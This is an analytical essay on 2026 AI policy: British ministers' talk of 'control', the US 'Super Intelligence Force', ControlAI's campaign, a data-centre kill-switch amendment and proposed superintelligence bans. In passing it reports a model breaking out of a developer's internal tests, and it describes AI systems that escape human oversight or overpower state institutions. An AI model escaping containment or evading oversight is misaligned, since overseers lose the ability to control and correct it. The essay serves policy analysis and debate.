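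On 30 November, Burnham read the Commons Liaison Committee their conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this, but said more firmly that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes both passages.

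These two claims need different kinds of support. The first is a judgement, because nobody can observe the future pace of AI. The second, that nobody can show the safety methods would work, concerns the current evidence, and an institute that has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested is well placed to make it. Someone who doubts that runaway self-improvement is near can still find the second claim alarming.

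Burnham told the committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what he wants in the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

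His office described this as a compact on "AI safety", 21 months after the institute dropped that word from its name. The compact's content probably matters more than the return of the word. Three of Burnham's four points concern how developers behave and whether their systems follow instructions. These concerns go well beyond the cyberattacks and weapons that dominated official statements in early 2025.

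However, the timetable is slow for a tipping point. The G20 leaders do not meet until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. In the meantime, the institute is to publish details of possible international standards. Burnham has "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

The binding measures he described address misuse of AI rather than loss of control. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He wanted to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher fines. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. For loss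 of control, the prime minister relied on diplomacy and a request. That is partly because he can legislate for British hospitals far more easily than for American laboratories, but Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

### The American "Super Intelligence Force"

In Washington, AI policy also moved towards the security agencies, but with a very different message. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

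The force's name could mislead anyone who has followed the debate about superintelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new brand name for AI in general, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. His use of the term therefore doesn't imply that he shares the fear that usually goes with it. He told the force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", to protect Americans' interests and to improve their lives.

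The force's membership is as much economic as military. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office are also members. The Associated Press describes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as a member, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes him as joint head. His role matters because the commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and a force he jointly leads might take more interest in how companies treat the public than one that an intelligence chief runs alone.

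In Paris, Vance argued for American leadership and for protecting American technology. Both goals fit Trump's description of the new force, so Vance's place on it doesn't show that he has changed his mind since then.

The force's reported tasks are to coordinate federal work and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Neither task gives it authority over developers, so it will need some other law to compel them to do anything. A few days before announcing the force, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press said the arrangement would have the industry "effectively self-police". Britain's institute also relies on companies' consent, but it has its own scientists looking for what the companies have missed.

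### Why officials say "control"

None of the British statements from MI5's speech through Burnham's evidence presented human extinction as the government's own concern. His office's published account of that evidence does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". When MPs questioned him after an Anthropic researcher warned about the end of the species, he acknowledged "risks to national security".

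Burnham's statement was more worried than Sunak's in 2023, although it did not mention extinction. It treated loss of control as a near and serious possibility, whereas Sunak quoted the extinction sentence but played the danger down. Both said they did not wish to be alarmist. Judging how worried each government was by searching for the word "extinction" would therefore give the wrong result.

"Control" is a useful term for officials. It describes something that testers can partly measure, and it suggests practical tasks, such as building an off switch or reporting an incident. A minister can also defend using it without having to explain how a computer program might kill everyone. But the term leaves unclear how much could be lost. The institute's directors wrote only of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean anything from a week without benefit payments to human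 extinction. The case for stopping a company from taking a risk at all is stronger when the possible loss is larger, so a government that never describes the loss has a harder time making that case.

The same difficulty arose internationally in September, when a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris statement in 2025, responded with a more specific demand. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), its policy director called for immediate limits on companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Until someone decides how much automation is too much, a government can endorse human control in principle while companies keep automating their research.

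The European Union has gone further in law than Britain, through ordinary product regulation. Parts of its AI Act that took effect in August 2026 require developers to test their models and be more open about them, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A company that offers its models in Europe must therefore already do some of what Burnham is asking for by law. Australia has copied Britain's voluntary approach.

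## What telling politicians about extinction has achieved

While ministers avoided the word "extinction", campaigners were using it with MPs and peers, usually one at a time. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. It put the extinction claim in writing, asked politicians to sign it and counted the signatures, so its campaign is an unusually good case for judging whether extinction messaging works.

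### From cold emails to 125 signatures

ControlAI's staff contact a politician, hold a briefing and ask for a signature on a statement. They then encourage the politician to speak publicly and look for something he or she can do in Parliament. About three full-time advisers did this work in Britain. By 5 May 2026 they had 125 signatories from several parties, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

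The assessment reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 of the 125 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories were probably recruited in other ways. Some signed by email, and others agreed before their meeting had properly started. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails.

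The conversion rate of nearly one in two may also not hold across Parliament as a whole. People who accept a meeting about superintelligence from a group they have never heard of are probably more curious or worried about it than colleagues who ignore the email.

Two members of Torchbearer Community wrote the assessment. The group works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff helped to found it. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The assessment discloses all this and concludes that donors should give ControlAI more money.

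At least one of their figures is too high. They put the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing all 125 by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses. But 32 of the 125 don't sit in either house. The other 93 make up between 6% and 7% of Westminster's members, and counting members of the devolved legislatures in both the signatories and the total gives about 7%.

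ControlAI also ranks at or near the top for speed in the paper's comparison with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, recruited 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI recruited about 70 a year at Westminster. Its record looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had roughly 46 after sixteen months. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and majority public support, and ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was.

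How quickly a campaign recruits politicians is a modest test of its success. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change. Signing a motion is easy, but the campaign also got the Climate Change Act passed. ControlAI has no law yet, and it has had little access to the people who could introduce one. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

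### What the signatories put their names to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first refers to the 2023 statement, reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician can endorse this without taking a view on whether AI could kill everyone, because it only reports what others have said. In the second paragraph, the signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine, then state as their own view that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask Britain to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

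A peer who worries mainly about cyberattacks could sign this, and so could an MP who just wants the government to keep a promise. The 125 signatures therefore don't show how much effect the word "extinction" had.

When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and parliamentary staffers, they replied that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. That prediction was wrong, as a former AI minister, two bishops and a former head of the civil service have since signed. The word may still have put some people off. Slightly more than half of the unconvinced politicians who took a meeting did not sign, and there is no way of knowing how many would have signed a version without it.

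ControlAI also describes its achievement in security terms. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, says it tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words", but describes the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. That description is fair, because the signatories' own claim is about security.

Some politicians have gone further than the statement. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government "to publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers have tended to respond by discussing narrower matters. In February Baroness Berger, a ControlAI supporter, asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect Britain. The government replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects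 on the economy and national security (also recorded by Parallel Parliament). When an MP raised existential risk in May, Narayan offered a new power over chatbots alongside regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

### The kill-switch amendment

The campaign's first attempt at legislation was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled the amendment in March 2026 after drafting it with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including two Conservatives.

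*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister could have done this only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result was a "catastrophic risk". The term covered large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies.

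Extinction would easily meet the third condition, but the clause never mentions it. Superintelligence appears near the end, in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months. The list includes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this wording as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence, which somewhat overstates the importance of an item in a reporting duty.

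The power was also limited to AI systems already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It might not have covered a model that broke out of a developer's internal tests, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI a month after MPs debated the clause. A British minister also could not have used it to switch off a data centre abroad, such as one in Texas.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, one supporter warned of "extremely dangerous consequences for humanity" if AI systems acted outside human control. Narayan replied that the bill already allowed ministers to direct the organisations it regulated when a compromised network threatened national security. They could, for instance, make an organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it. This is a real power, but ministers using it would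 be treating a runaway AI system as a kind of cyber incident. MPs never voted on Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three others they voted on that day.

Four months later, the government said it would explore extending the same bill to cover loss of control. Sobel's amendment may have helped, since it had shown ministers where such a clause could go. But the summer's incidents explain the announcement at least as well, and they would have put pressure on ministers without any campaign.

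### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The bill would ban developing or using superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Under this definition, a court would not have to measure intelligence or estimate the chance of extinction. But prosecution after the fact is unlikely to work against a system that can defeat the army.

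The drafters therefore also target the steps that lead there. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as weapons. Automating AI research would itself be a crime. The draft treats research as automated when an AI system substantially shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. This definition is at least an answer to how much automation is too much, which governments calling for human "control" have left open.

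An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions would not be a defence to deliberate development.

When Sobel presented the bill, he told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. He did not lead with human extinction, although nine months earlier, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he had cited experts' warnings of it as a reason for an international prohibition. In 2026 he wrote for PoliticsHome that ministers should treat the danger as "a national security priority". He may have concluded that warnings of extinction attract people to a cause but that it takes security arguments to persuade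 them to legislate, or he may just have adjusted to a government that talks about security.

The change of language did not persuade the government, which said the ban wasn't the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government left room for narrower measures on national security. Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes their call for "a coalition of the willing" against a "national and international security threat". The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty.

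In November Burnham did choose the G20 as a venue, but for a compact on human control of AI rather than a ban. The letter may have influenced that choice, although a prime minister looking for an international forum in 2027 would probably have thought of the G20 anyway. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government support.

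The Anthropic researcher's extinction warning in September led to a question in the Commons, but Burnham answered in the same national security terms that campaigners had heard all year.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and he cited AI companies' own admissions that they might lose control of their technology. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, and Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office sets out prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate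 death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) reports that Sanders wanted candidates "to start talking about it now". Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a milder American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and the homeland security secretary could order developers to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, refers to systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI started, so he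 presumably chose the milder phrase for reasons other than doubt. The phrase may not explain Moran's support, though, because an off switch is a much smaller request than a ban, and a legislator could prefer it however the risk was described.

### The dispute over what to say

ControlAI is explicit about extinction because, as Andrea argues, countries won't commit the money and political capital needed to prevent superintelligence unless they understand the danger and take it at least as seriously as nuclear war. For example, Sobel's bill includes life imprisonment for automating a research project, which looks absurd unless the possible loss is enormous.

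Critics of this approach worry about credibility, because extinction sounds outlandish to many people hearing about it for the first time, and a politician who repeats the warning may look foolish if several uneventful years follow. ControlAI's statement also relies on the authority of company heads, so it is open to Vance's complaint about incumbents who ask for regulation. That complaint is weaker against a ban, since a company trying to build superintelligence would gain little from making it a crime. Even so, 125 politicians have accepted the risk of looking foolish, though most of them are backbenchers, peers or members of devolved legislatures. A minister who said the same thing would immediately have to explain what the government was doing about it.

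Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

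This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about Parliament, because the participants were members of the public who had read some headlines. MPs can worry about two things at once, but the time to debate a bill is limited, and so is the number of laws a department can draft. The UK institute did drop its work on bias in 2025, although ministers cited security and growth as the reasons and did not mention extinction.

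Security language can cause problems too, by narrowing the issue to misuse, as it largely did in Vance's speech and CAISI's instructions. Campaigners can reply that Sobel's amendment and bill both cover systems that act on their own, and that MI5 has also warned about such systems. But a government can easily agree that something is a security threat and then offer its ordinary powers over computer networks, as Narayan's answer in June shows.

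Warning politicians about superintelligence can also encourage a race to build it. If superintelligence could overpower an army, some officials will conclude that their own country should have it first. Trump's task force already has the job of keeping America ahead in what he calls "super intelligence". Even within ControlAI's coalition, there is support for both limiting AI and investing in it. Berger said in an interview that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Those capabilities need not be superintelligent, so she isn't contradicting herself, but a treasury minister could easily fund the investment and forget the security threat and guardrails.

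Andrea instead models security on the agreements and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to cut their arsenals. Extinction warnings don't reliably prevent racing either, since someone who believes that superintelligence is both deadly and inevitable may want the most careful country or company to build it first.

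Another worry is that security agencies keep much of their evidence secret, which makes it hard for Parliament to question them. Sobel's amendment addressed this by requiring ministers to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. The UK institute has "security" in its name but still publicly disclosed an incident of its own in August.

There appears to be no published experiment that tests extinction wording against security wording on legislators, so both sides rely on anecdote and judgement about the audience that matters most. ControlAI could run one by randomly giving politicians different versions of its statement, but there are few legislators, so the results would be imprecise. If it had split its 160 meetings evenly between two versions, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more in the share who signed.
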